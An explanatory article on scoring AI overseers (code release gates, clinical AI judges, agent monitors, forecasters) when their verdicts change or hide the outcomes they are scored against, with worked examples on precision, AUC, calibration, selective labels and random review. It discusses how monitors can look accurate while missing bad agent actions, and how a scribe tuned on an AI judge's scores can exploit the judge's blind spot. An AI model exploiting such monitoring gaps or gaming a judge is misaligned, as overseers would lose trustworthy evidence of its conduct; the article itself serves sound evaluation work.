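# Scoring AI judges, monitors and forecasters against outcomes they help cause

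## What goes wrong when an AI overseer is scored on outcomes it influences?

An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, monitors, reviews or forecasts, and whose output people or other systems act on. Some overseers read proposed changes to a program and point out faults. Others grade notes written by a medical AI, or estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month. Each output is a verdict, which can be a flag, a score, a pass or fail, a review comment or a probability. Overseers are in demand largely because AI systems now write more than people can check. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one documentation system that drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week.

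Overseers make mistakes too, so someone has to check them, usually by waiting to see what happens. The later event or record used to score a verdict is its outcome measure. For example, the American College of Surgeons has a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of death or complications from 21 facts known before surgery. Its makers built it from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, and those records already showed how each operation had turned out. Comparing estimates with outcomes in such records is a fair test because the calculator did not influence those outcomes.

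Ordinary validation assumes that predictions don't affect the outcomes they are scored against. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that machine learning's basic problem statement includes this assumption, since it treats the process that generates the data as staying the same whatever a model predicts. Once surgeons consult a surgical risk calculator, this is no longer safe to assume. A surgeon who sees a high predicted risk of death may cancel the operation, and the patient goes home alive. The record then shows that a patient the calculator rated as high-risk survived. A verdict is performative when it changes the probability of the outcome it concerns. The score of a performative verdict combines how well the overseer judged the case with how people responded to the verdict.

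### A release gate scored three ways

Suppose a software company runs an AI release gate, an overseer that reads every code change before it ships and flags the ones it classifies as faulty. The gate reviews 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 170 of them, 80 faulty and 90 sound.

Engineers with unlimited time could inspect all 1,000 changes without seeing the flags and get the true figures. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, is 80/170, or 47%. Recall, the share of truly bad cases that the gate flags, is 80/100, or 80%. Reports on overseers need both, because a single agreement figure can hide the failures that matter. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example in which an AI judge and a group of clinicians agree on 90 of 100 medical notes, while the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. Recall is 90% if 50 of the notes are unsafe but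 0% if the five missed notes are the only unsafe ones, and agreement is 90% in both cases. They cite a similar result from an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system, where AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, under a plain pass-or-fail instruction, passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

Now suppose the gate's verdicts are the same as before, but the company acts on them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every faulty change causes an incident if released unrepaired and that sound changes never do. Engineers repair whatever is wrong with the 170 flagged changes before release, so none of them causes an incident. Measured against incidents, the gate's precision is 0/170, or 0%. A stricter company, given the same verdicts, rejects all 170 changes and counts each rejection as confirmation that the change was bad, which makes the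 precision 170/170, or 100%.

| Outcome measure | Flagged changes counted as bad | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found by full inspection | 80 of 170 | 47% | 80% | 0.85 |
| Incidents, after engineers repair every flagged change | 0 of 170 | 0% | 0% | 0.41 |
| Rejections and incidents, after the company rejects every flagged change | 170 of 170 | 100% | 89% | 0.95 |

The last column gives the gate's discrimination, which is how well its scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The standard measure is the AUC, the chance that the gate scored a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the repairs, the only incidents come from the 20 faulty changes that the gate missed, so the gate had cleared every change that led to an incident. The AUC therefore drops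 to 0.41, which is worse than chance, even though the gate catches four in five faults.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, suffers in the same way. Suppose the gate correctly gives each flagged change a 47% chance of being faulty and each unflagged one a 2.4% chance. The 47% looks far too high when scored against incidents after repair, and too low when scored against rejections. The 2.4% remains accurate in both cases because nobody acted on the unflagged changes.

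With these errors, the scores don't even rank good gates above bad ones. A gate that flagged 170 changes at random would catch about 17 faults, a true precision of 10%, but it would score 0% under full repair and 100% under full rejection, the same scores as the real gate. The number of incidents does separate the two gates (20 for the real one, about 83 for the random one), but only because both saw the same 1,000 changes. If engineers fix half of the faults that the real gate catches, 40 flagged changes cause incidents and measured precision is 24%, and it falls further as they fix more.

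### From the verdict to the score

A verdict can influence its own score along four causal paths.

An overseer's verdict affects its own score most directly when people act on the verdict and their action changes the event being scored. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. A high-risk prediction triggers follow-up care, which keeps the patient out of hospital and makes the prediction wrong. The prediction is self-defeating because it made readmission less likely. The other model predicts death. Doctors who see a high probability of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient dies, the prediction turns out right. This prediction is self-fulfilling, since it made death more likely. The mortality model ends up with the better record, even though the readmission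 model is the one that helped its patients. Whether a verdict makes an event more or less likely depends on how people respond to it, so nobody can determine the direction of the effect from the model alone.

A verdict can also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves never learns whether the others would have repaid. Statisticians call such data selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only for cases that received a certain verdict or decision. The rejected code changes are an example. They never run, so only releasing some of them at random would show how they behave. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a more familiar defect, label bias, in which the available outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters. Its example is a healthcare algorithm whose evaluation used patients'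 costs as a proxy for their needs. Costs would be a poor proxy even if no one had acted on the algorithm's output, whereas selective labels arise because someone acted on a verdict.

Sometimes an overseer's verdict influences how a person records an event without changing the event itself. If an engineer sees the gate's flag before labeling a change "faulty" or "sound", the label is no longer independent of the flag. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for monitoring AI systems used by experts, acknowledges this problem in its own design. Experts see a score for how well each AI output fits the evidence, and they can override the output. A low score may prompt an override, so a high override rate among low-scoring outputs is weak evidence that the scores are any good. The proposal therefore uses downstream outcomes as its main test. This avoids relying on the expert's opinion, but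 an override also changes what happens next, so the score can still affect the outcomes used to test it.

An AI judge affects outcomes most slowly when its verdicts become training data. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an AI scribe whose note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note passes because the AI judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions. If the team then retrains the scribe on the judge's verdicts, the omission may persist or spread, and the judge's scores can keep rising while the notes get worse. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score selects for the same blind spot, even without retraining. The paper therefore distinguishes judges that only observe, judges that shape or select outputs, and judges that supply training labels. Agreement with clinicians can support a claim about what the judge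 measures, but it can't show that a system changed in response to the judge's scores is better for patients.

One rejected code change can involve all four paths. The rejection prevents an incident, and nobody sees how the code would have run. An engineer who has seen the flag records the change as faulty, and that record goes into the training set for the next version of the gate.

### Can a published prediction be true?

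Economists faced this problem long before AI overseers existed. In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service sold forecasts of the American business cycle. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, spent part of his time at Harvard writing a book against such forecasting, which was published in Austria in 1928. As Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, Morgenstern argued that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared this to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. In an economy, far more people are guessing about one another, and Morgenstern saw no end to the chain of guesses.

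Morgenstern worried about forecasts that defeat themselves. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a sound bank that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He reserved the term for a belief that is false at the start and then causes the behaviour that makes it true, but current usage also covers predictions that were partly true from the start. Merton mentioned the self-defeating kind only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy".

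Merton also saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy produces evidence in its own favour. The prophet, he wrote, "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. His main example was the white trade unionist who kept Black workers out of the union on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers few other jobs, and many did break strikes, so the facts seemed to support the unionist's view. A change in the decision exposed the error, because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. More data from the unions that still excluded them would only have repeated the error. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes this as a general difficulty in testing predictions, since events may confirm a false prediction that fulfils itself and refute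 a correct one that defeats itself.

Two papers from 1954 answered the more pessimistic claim that a published social forecast cannot be right. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied market prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three asked whether there is a prediction that still comes true after everyone has reacted to its publication. Such a prediction is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the true probability of the outcome once people have acted on it.

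A line graph can show why a continuous response has a fixed point, which is a prediction that equals the result it produces. The horizontal axis is the published probability of an event, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that the event then has. Prediction and result are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response line gives the result of each possible prediction. It starts on or above the diagonal, since no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, since none is above 1. Because the line is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and every point where it does is a fixed point. In symbols, if the response function R is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then R(p) = p for at least one p.

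Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a software release will cause an outage. If the published figure is 0%, engineers relax and the true probability is 60%. If it is 100%, they test hard and the true probability is 10%. If the true probability R changes linearly with the published probability p, then R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 60% produces a true risk of 30%, but correcting the forecast to 30% raises the risk to 45%. Publishing 40% produces a true risk of 40%, so that forecast is correct even though it changes the engineers' behaviour.

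How steep such lines are in practice is an empirical question. The line is flat for Halley's comet because forecasts have no effect on it, so ordinary validation works. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction market prices can steer donors, journalists and officials, but concedes that earlier research found the effects of public forecasts to be mixed and often overstated. After Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, the market odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day. Alarm in his party also rose, but both increases followed the debate, so their timing doesn't show that the odds moved the party.

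The 1954 result is also limited because it establishes only that a correct prediction exists. To find it, as Palacio-Vera notes, the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

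The continuity assumption can fail for AI overseers, because many of them act through thresholds. Suppose an automatic rule blocks any release with a published outage risk of 50% or more. If the published risk is below 50%, the release goes ahead and the true risk is 70%. Otherwise the release is blocked and the true risk is zero. The response line drops from 70% to zero at the threshold without meeting the diagonal, so no published number is right. John Barrow made this objection to Simon's proof in a letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that the theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices.

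*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses the theory of performative prediction, which machine-learning researchers have developed since 2020, to show that a forecaster who may randomise can always be calibrated, however abruptly people respond. Under the blocking rule, the forecaster could publish 49.9% five times in seven and 50% otherwise. Five releases in seven would go out, 70% of those would cause outages, and the overall outage rate would be 50%, almost exactly the average forecast. But the two forecasts would differ by only 0.1 percentage points, while the actual risk would be 70% for the releases that go out and zero for those that are blocked. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

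A smooth response line can also cross the diagonal more than once. In a version of Merton's bank, the chance of failure is 10% while the published figure is below 30%, climbs steeply to 90% as the figure rises to 70%, and then stays there. The line meets the diagonal at 10%, 50% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be perfectly calibrated, but depositors would have good reason to prefer the first. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also raises the possibility of more than one self-fulfilling prediction for an AI system that predicts share prices for people who trade on its output, since a predicted fall can cause the sell-off that makes it true.

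## Can an overseer look accurate while its verdicts make outcomes worse?

An overseer can look accurate while its verdicts make outcomes worse, and its score can even improve because of the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this for medical models that predict a patient's outcome and so influence who gets treatment. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats patients who gain nothing from it and turns away those who would have benefited. Patients with fast-growing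 tumours die sooner than before, which makes growth rate an even better predictor of survival.

Here is an invented example of how this affects the AUC. A hospital treats 100 robust patients and 100 frail ones, and 80 of the robust patients and 60 of the frail ones survive. A model built from the hospital's records correctly gives robust patients an 80% chance of survival and frail patients 60%. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 70%. Robust patients survive at the same rate as before, but only 30 of 100 frail patients survive without treatment.

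| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients: survivors, deaths | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |
| Frail patients: survivors, deaths | 60, 40 | 30, 70 |
| Overall survival | 140/200 = 70% | 110/200 = 55% |
| Share of survivors who were robust | 80/140 = 57% | 80/110 = 73% |
| Share of deaths that were frail patients | 40/60 = 67% | 70/90 = 78% |
| AUC (average of the two shares) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

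The last line uses a shortcut from the proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues. When a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of deaths that occurred among patients with the lower score. Both shares rise here, although the model ranks every patient as it did before. The AUC rose because 30 more frail patients died, which widened the survival gap between robust and frail patients from 20 percentage points to 50.

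In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, described how a hospital with good intentions could get into this position. Doctors plan to use a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement to find the patients who need intensive rehabilitation. But places are scarce, so the hospital gives them to the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the model's predictions.

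### The same rise in AUC can mean benefit or harm

In the theorem, the combination of a model and the threshold at which doctors act on it is "self-fulfilling" if the model's AUC is at least as high after deployment as before. The combination is "harmful" if some group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old treatment policy.

In this simplified setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as being robust or frail, and the treatment and outcome are also yes-or-no. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one. It now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above the threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. The new policy treats one group and not the other, so treatment changes for exactly one group.

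In this setting, a model is sure to be self-fulfilling if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups. The model is harmful if the new policy withdraws treatment from a group the treatment was helping, or gives it to a group the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how well the model predicted past outcomes, so a high AUC in validation, even on another hospital's records, doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit.

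The effect of adopting the model depends on the old treatment policy, though. Another hospital with the same kinds of patients might never have offered the treatment, so that 50 robust and 30 frail patients survived. When it adopts the same model and threshold, it starts treating robust patients, and 80 of them survive. Overall survival rises from 40% to 55%, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The two hospitals' records after adoption are identical, so nobody could tell from those records alone that 30 more patients survived at one hospital and 30 fewer at the other.

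Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out all the combinations in a table, which can be condensed as follows.

| Predicted outcome and new policy | Old policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival: treat patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable, such as survival: treat patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
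| Undesirable, such as a heart attack: treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack: treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, either because the group with the better outlook has improved or because the group with the worse outlook has deteriorated. We can tell which happened from the old policy, because it determines whose treatment changed.

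A falling AUC can therefore be good news. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks when nobody takes a preventive drug. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk patients, which halves their heart attacks to 20. The AUC drops to 0.60 because the groups' heart attack rates are now closer. Many medical tests exist so that the illness they predict can be prevented. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a woman who learns that she carries a BRCA mutation, which raises her risk of breast cancer, and has a double mastectomy to prevent it.

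In another comment for the Science Media Centre, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, warned that a hospital might withdraw a model because its performance had dropped, even though better care caused the drop. Regulators could make the same mistake. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that American and European medicines regulators plan for AI models after deployment seems to focus on predictive performance.

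The table works only if the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. Suppose a third hospital used to treat a random half of each group, and 65 robust and 45 frail patients survived. After it adopts the model and treats only robust patients, 80 robust and 30 frail patients survive. The AUC again rises from 0.60 to 0.75, but overall survival stays at 55% because the 15 additional robust survivors are offset by 15 additional deaths among frail patients. Most real treatment policies are mixed like this, and most real models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking in retrospect whether a model that a hospital adopted without proper evaluation did harm.

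Their evidence is also theoretical, since they used no patient data. They simulated many combinations of patient risk and treatment effect, and found harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme effects or large differences in how well the treatment worked in the two groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Fybish and Susnjak cite some evidence of the mechanism from practice, in medical research where pessimistic resuscitation decisions affected survival. Simpson said in 2025 that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use AI outcome models widely. He also thought the problem was less acute for diagnostic tools, where the main concern is false alarms and missed cases.

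### What a change in calibration reveals

Checking calibration would have exposed the problem in the first hospital, where the model gave frail patients a 60% chance of survival and only 30% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated on the historical records and stays calibrated after deployment, then it has not changed the outcome it predicts in either group.

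The proof relies on the model giving robust and frail patients different survival probabilities. If the model was calibrated before deployment, each probability equals that group's old survival rate. If it is still calibrated afterwards, each probability also equals the new rate, so the old and new rates must be the same. Either doctors treat both groups as they did before, or their changes in treatment made no difference to survival.

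The paper concludes that such models are "useless for decision-making", which goes too far because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy.

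Calibration is also less informative when a model uses many features, because different kinds of patient then share a score. Among patients with a predicted survival of 60%, a new policy might save ten who would have died and cause the deaths of ten who would have lived, and the observed survival rate would still be 60%.

A loss of calibration doesn't show why outcomes no longer match the predictions. In the theorem's setting, only the policy changes, so the new policy did harm if survival is below the predicted rate and helped if survival is above it. In a real hospital, the mismatch could also have other causes: patients may have become sicker, other treatments may have improved, or the model may never have suited the local population.

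A model can also seem to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its warnings, as with the readmission model that kept patients out of hospital. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, including van Amsterdam, 2025) suggests measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they nearly always do, apparent inaccuracy could be a sign that the model is working.

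Recalibrating the model on recent records can remove the warning sign, its miscalibration, without correcting the harm. If the first hospital lowers its prediction for frail patients to 30%, the model will be calibrated and will keep its higher AUC, but frail patients will still go untreated. The original 60% was a correct estimate of how frail patients would do with treatment. The hospital's mistake was to assume that patients with a poor outlook would gain little from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome under each treatment option. Such a model would have shown doctors that frail patients had a 60% chance of survival with treatment and 30% without. It would need data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why some past patients received treatment and others didn't.

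Calibration after deployment is much easier if the model doesn't also have to match the historical records. Perdomo's randomising forecaster can stay calibrated however abruptly people respond, and Perdomo also shows that its forecasts are practical to compute. For each new case, the forecaster adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and looks for a forecast that makes the sum zero. After n cases it has n forecasting rules, and from then on it picks one at random for each new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth.

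As with the blocked software releases, forecasts can be well calibrated and still be nearly worthless. In an example from Perdomo, the true chance of an event depends on the forecast. It is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a figure just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0.25, equal to the entire variance of the outcome.

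A forecast of 0% would have scored far better, because the event would then have happened 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01. But a team that tested this forecast on its existing records would reject it, because those records were collected when everyone had heard a forecast of about 50%. A forecast of 100% would also have an error of 0.01, since the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a patient's death, forecasting 100% instead of 0% would raise the death rate from 1% to 99% without changing the error score.

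### A monitor that gives up on hard tasks

The same thing can happen with an AI monitor that decides which tasks get help. Suppose a company has AI agents working on 100 easy programming tasks and 100 hard ones, and it gives every task extra attempts and some advice from an engineer. Eighty of the easy tasks succeed with or without this help, but the help raises the number of hard tasks that succeed from 30 to 60. To save money, the company installs a monitor that flags tasks it predicts will fail and withdraws help from them. The monitor flags all the hard tasks.

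Failures among the flagged tasks rise from 40 to 70. The monitor's precision therefore rises from 40% to 70%, its recall from 67% to 78% and its AUC from 0.62 to 0.75, while the company completes 30 fewer tasks. Suppose a rival company that had never offered help uses the same monitor to send help to the flagged tasks. It completes 30 more tasks, but all three measures fall, with precision dropping from 70% to 40%. A buyer who compared the two records would probably conclude that the first company had the better monitor.

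Withdrawing help could still be the right decision if the help costs more than the 30 tasks are worth. The company would need to know how many flagged tasks would have succeeded with help, which the monitor's accuracy doesn't measure. Unlike a patient, a programming task can be run again, so the company could repeat some of the flagged tasks with help and count the successes.

An AI system's accuracy can rise without any improvement in the system. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a study in which 201 participants played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, where the reward depends on what a predictor expected the player to choose. After each round, participants saw the AI's prediction, their own choice and the result. They didn't know how the AI made its predictions. Its method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as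 people increasingly behaved as predicted. Participants' beliefs about its accuracy stayed at about 58% on average, so growing trust doesn't explain the change. The study didn't test whether the predictions harmed anyone, but an evaluator who looked only at the later rounds would have credited the AI with skill it didn't have.

### How self-fulfilling predictions hide mistakes

Philosophers have asked what is wrong with a self-fulfilling prediction, apart from any harm it does, if it comes true. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that its truth protects it from scrutiny. People usually discover a bad prediction when events contradict it. But a self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the events that confirm it, as Merton saw, so any mistakes in it are "errors without error signals".

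They illustrate this with three police captains who receive daily predictions of crime hotspots. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime because more of them are there to notice it. After a month the predictions look good, and the captain trusts them more. The second captain rotates which officers patrol the hotspots but keeps their number the same. Recorded crime there is no higher than elsewhere, so this captain starts looking for a fault. The third sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress. Less crime is recorded there, so the predictions fail and this captain also has reason to investigate. All three received equally bad predictions, but the first captain had the least chance of finding out, because sending extra officers made the predictions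 come true.

Mertens argues that the problem remains even when a prediction is right. Two coma patients, Avery and Blake, have test results that predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a lasting disorder of consciousness. Doctors withdraw life support from both, and both die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered without severe disability. The hospital's records show two correct predictions, and nobody reviewing them later can tell the cases apart. Doctors therefore can't learn from the deaths whether the test is good or bad. Even if they know this, they still have to decide, since continuing treatment can also harm the patient and uses resources that others need.

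*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, an article on using AI to judge when treatment is pointless, suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It also suggests looking for patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome. Both would help, but doctors may have continued treatment because those patients looked more likely to recover, so their survival might not show how Blake would have done.

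The argument that self-fulfilling predictions give no warning applies most strongly to yes-or-no predictions like these. The problem is easier to detect when the predictions are probabilities. The frail patients' survival rate, for example, fell to half the predicted figure, though a team that tracked only the AUC would have missed this.

But some self-fulfilling predictions are useful. King and Mertens describe a 1968 school experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid intellectual progress. In fact, they had picked about a fifth of the children at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than their classmates. Doctors who use placebos likewise hope that a patient's expectation of getting better will help make it true.

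The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen takes this reply further in *Austinian model evaluation* (2023), which argues that changing the world can be a legitimate purpose of a model, and that people should then judge the model by whether its use achieved that purpose. The approach borrows from J. L. Austin's account of utterances, such as promises, that do something rather than describe something. Critics object that scientists should inform the public and let it make its own choices. *Performative Paternalism* (2025), which defends using models this way, quotes opponents who call it "a serious threat to democratic decision making". King and Mertens add that the method usually depends on someone being unaware of it. A forecast is really a plan if everyone involved knows that it exists only to bring about its own result.

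Van Basshuysen proposes judging a model by what its use achieved, which gives no support to using accuracy as a score. In the school experiment, the predictions were not based on any real knowledge of the children, so the fact that they came true did not show that the supposed test worked. Researchers could detect the benefit only because the children had been selected at random, which left classmates to compare them with.

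## What can be learned when a verdict decides which outcomes are seen?

In the hospital examples above, the records showed how every patient fared. Selective labels are harder to work with because the verdict also determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial, and an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether a model would decide better than people do.

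A model tested on such records is scored on a different probability from the one its users need. A court wants to know how likely a defendant is to miss trial if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the records show this only for defendants whom a judge has already thought safe to release. In symbols, the court wants P(Y | X) and the records give P(Y | X, D = 1), where Y is the outcome, X is the recorded facts and D = 1 means release.

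The problem also affects AI monitors that can block an AI agent's actions. A blocked action, like the code changes that the release gate rejected, never runs. An unflagged action runs, but reviewers rarely look at it because they spend their time on the flagged ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

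An unflagged action has already had its effect, which someone can check in the logs. Similarly, a pedestrian either carries contraband or doesn't, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) notes that the data may show which only if a police officer searches. A blocked action is harder to evaluate because its consequences never happened. Reviewers can only read it and judge whether it looks dangerous.

### Random review of unflagged actions

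Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 actions by AI agents and flags 200, and reviewers confirm that 120 of those are bad. The monitor's precision is 60%, but its recall is unknown because nobody has reviewed the other 9,800 actions. Recall would be 100% if none of them is bad, but only 10% if 1,080 are.

Low recall can go unnoticed in a widely used system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a 2021 evaluation of a sepsis alert sold by the medical software company Epic. The alert missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it went off for 18% of all hospital patients. A hospital that followed up only the alerts would have learned how many were false, but not how many patients with sepsis the system had missed.

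The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases. Suppose reviewers draw 490 of the 9,800 unflagged actions, or one in twenty, and find two bad ones. Each represents about 20, so the monitor missed about 40 bad actions. It caught 120, so its recall is about 120/160, or 75%.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only two bad actions. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad actions among the unflagged ones runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%, which corresponds to 5 to 144 missed actions and a recall of roughly 45% to 96%.

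The width of this interval depends much more on how many bad actions the reviewers find than on how many actions they read. If they keep reviewing one unflagged action in twenty until the monitor has handled 100,000 actions, and all the rates stay the same, they will have read 4,900 actions and found 20 bad ones. The interval for recall then narrows to about 66–83%. At ten minutes per review, the 4,900 reviews would take one person about 20 weeks. If failures were ten times rarer, reviewers would find only two bad actions in the same number of reviews, and the interval would be as wide as it was before the extra reviews.

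Finding no failures in a sample is weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose the monitor flags only 20 of 10,000 actions, reviewers confirm 12 as bad, and a random review of 490 unflagged actions finds no bad ones. As a rule of thumb, a clean review of n cases rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. In this example the limit is 0.6%, or about 61 missed bad actions, so the monitor could have caught as few as 12 of 73 bad actions, a recall of 16%. To be 95% confident that it missed no more than four, reviewers would have to read about 4,500 unflagged actions and find no bad ones.

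Reviewers' own mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If reviewers mistake one in every 250 sound actions for a bad one, they will report about two bad actions in 490 even when the monitor has missed none. A second reviewer should check every action reported as bad. Mixing flagged and unflagged actions in one unmarked queue also helps, so that reviewers can't be influenced by the flag.

Using the monitor's scores to choose the sample can give a more accurate estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose that 30 of the 40 missed actions are among 800 that scored just below the cutoff, and the other ten are among 9,000 with low scores. Reviewers could read 240 of the 800 and 250 of the 9,000, which is still 490 reviews. Each bad action found in the borderline group counts as 800/240, or about 3.3, and each one found in the low-scoring group counts as 36. This method, called inverse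 probability weighting, counts each observed case as one divided by its chance of being observed, so that the sample represents all 9,800 actions. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from about 28 to about 20.

Reviewing too many borderline actions and too few low-scoring ones increases the error. With 400 borderline reviews and only 90 low-scoring ones, the typical error rises to about 32, because a single bad action found in the low-scoring group would count as 100. The actions the monitor is confidently wrong about take the most reviews to find.

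### Weighting when the outcome never happened

Weighting can also be used to estimate outcomes that never happened, but only under stricter conditions. Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical files and lends to the 50 who make the better impression, and 45 of those repay. Each applicant seems to have had a 50% chance of a loan, so each borrower counts as two, and the estimate is that 90 of the 100 would have repaid.

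This would be a fair estimate if the officer had decided by tossing a coin. But if the interviews revealed anything about the applicants' reliability, the rejected applicants were worse risks. Perhaps only 25 would have repaid, which would make the true figure 70. The bank's records would be identical in both cases, because nobody wrote down what the officer noticed. More data of the same kind would only make the bank more confident in the wrong figure.

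*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states the two conditions under which weighting works. Whether an outcome is observed must depend only on recorded facts and chance, and every kind of case must have a nonzero probability of being observed. Under these conditions, the paper derives estimates and confidence sets for the best available trade-offs between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to two groups.

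The second condition often fails too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova mention that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail. If no judge releases such defendants, the chance of observing the outcome is zero, and no weight can correct for that.

### Strict and lenient judges

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. A lenient judge might release a defendant whom a strict judge would detain, so the lenient judge's records include outcomes that the strict judge's lack. Here is an invented example in which two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random.

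| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 700 |
| Released and missed trial | 180 | 100 |
| Detained, so outcome unknown | 100 | 300 |
| Fewest who would miss trial if all were released | 180 | 100 |
| Most who would miss trial if all were released | 280 | 400 |

Apart from chance, the two groups of defendants are alike, so the same number in each would miss trial if everyone were released. That number must lie in both judges' ranges, so it is between 180 and 280. Statisticians call it partial identification when data narrow an answer to a range but not to a single number.

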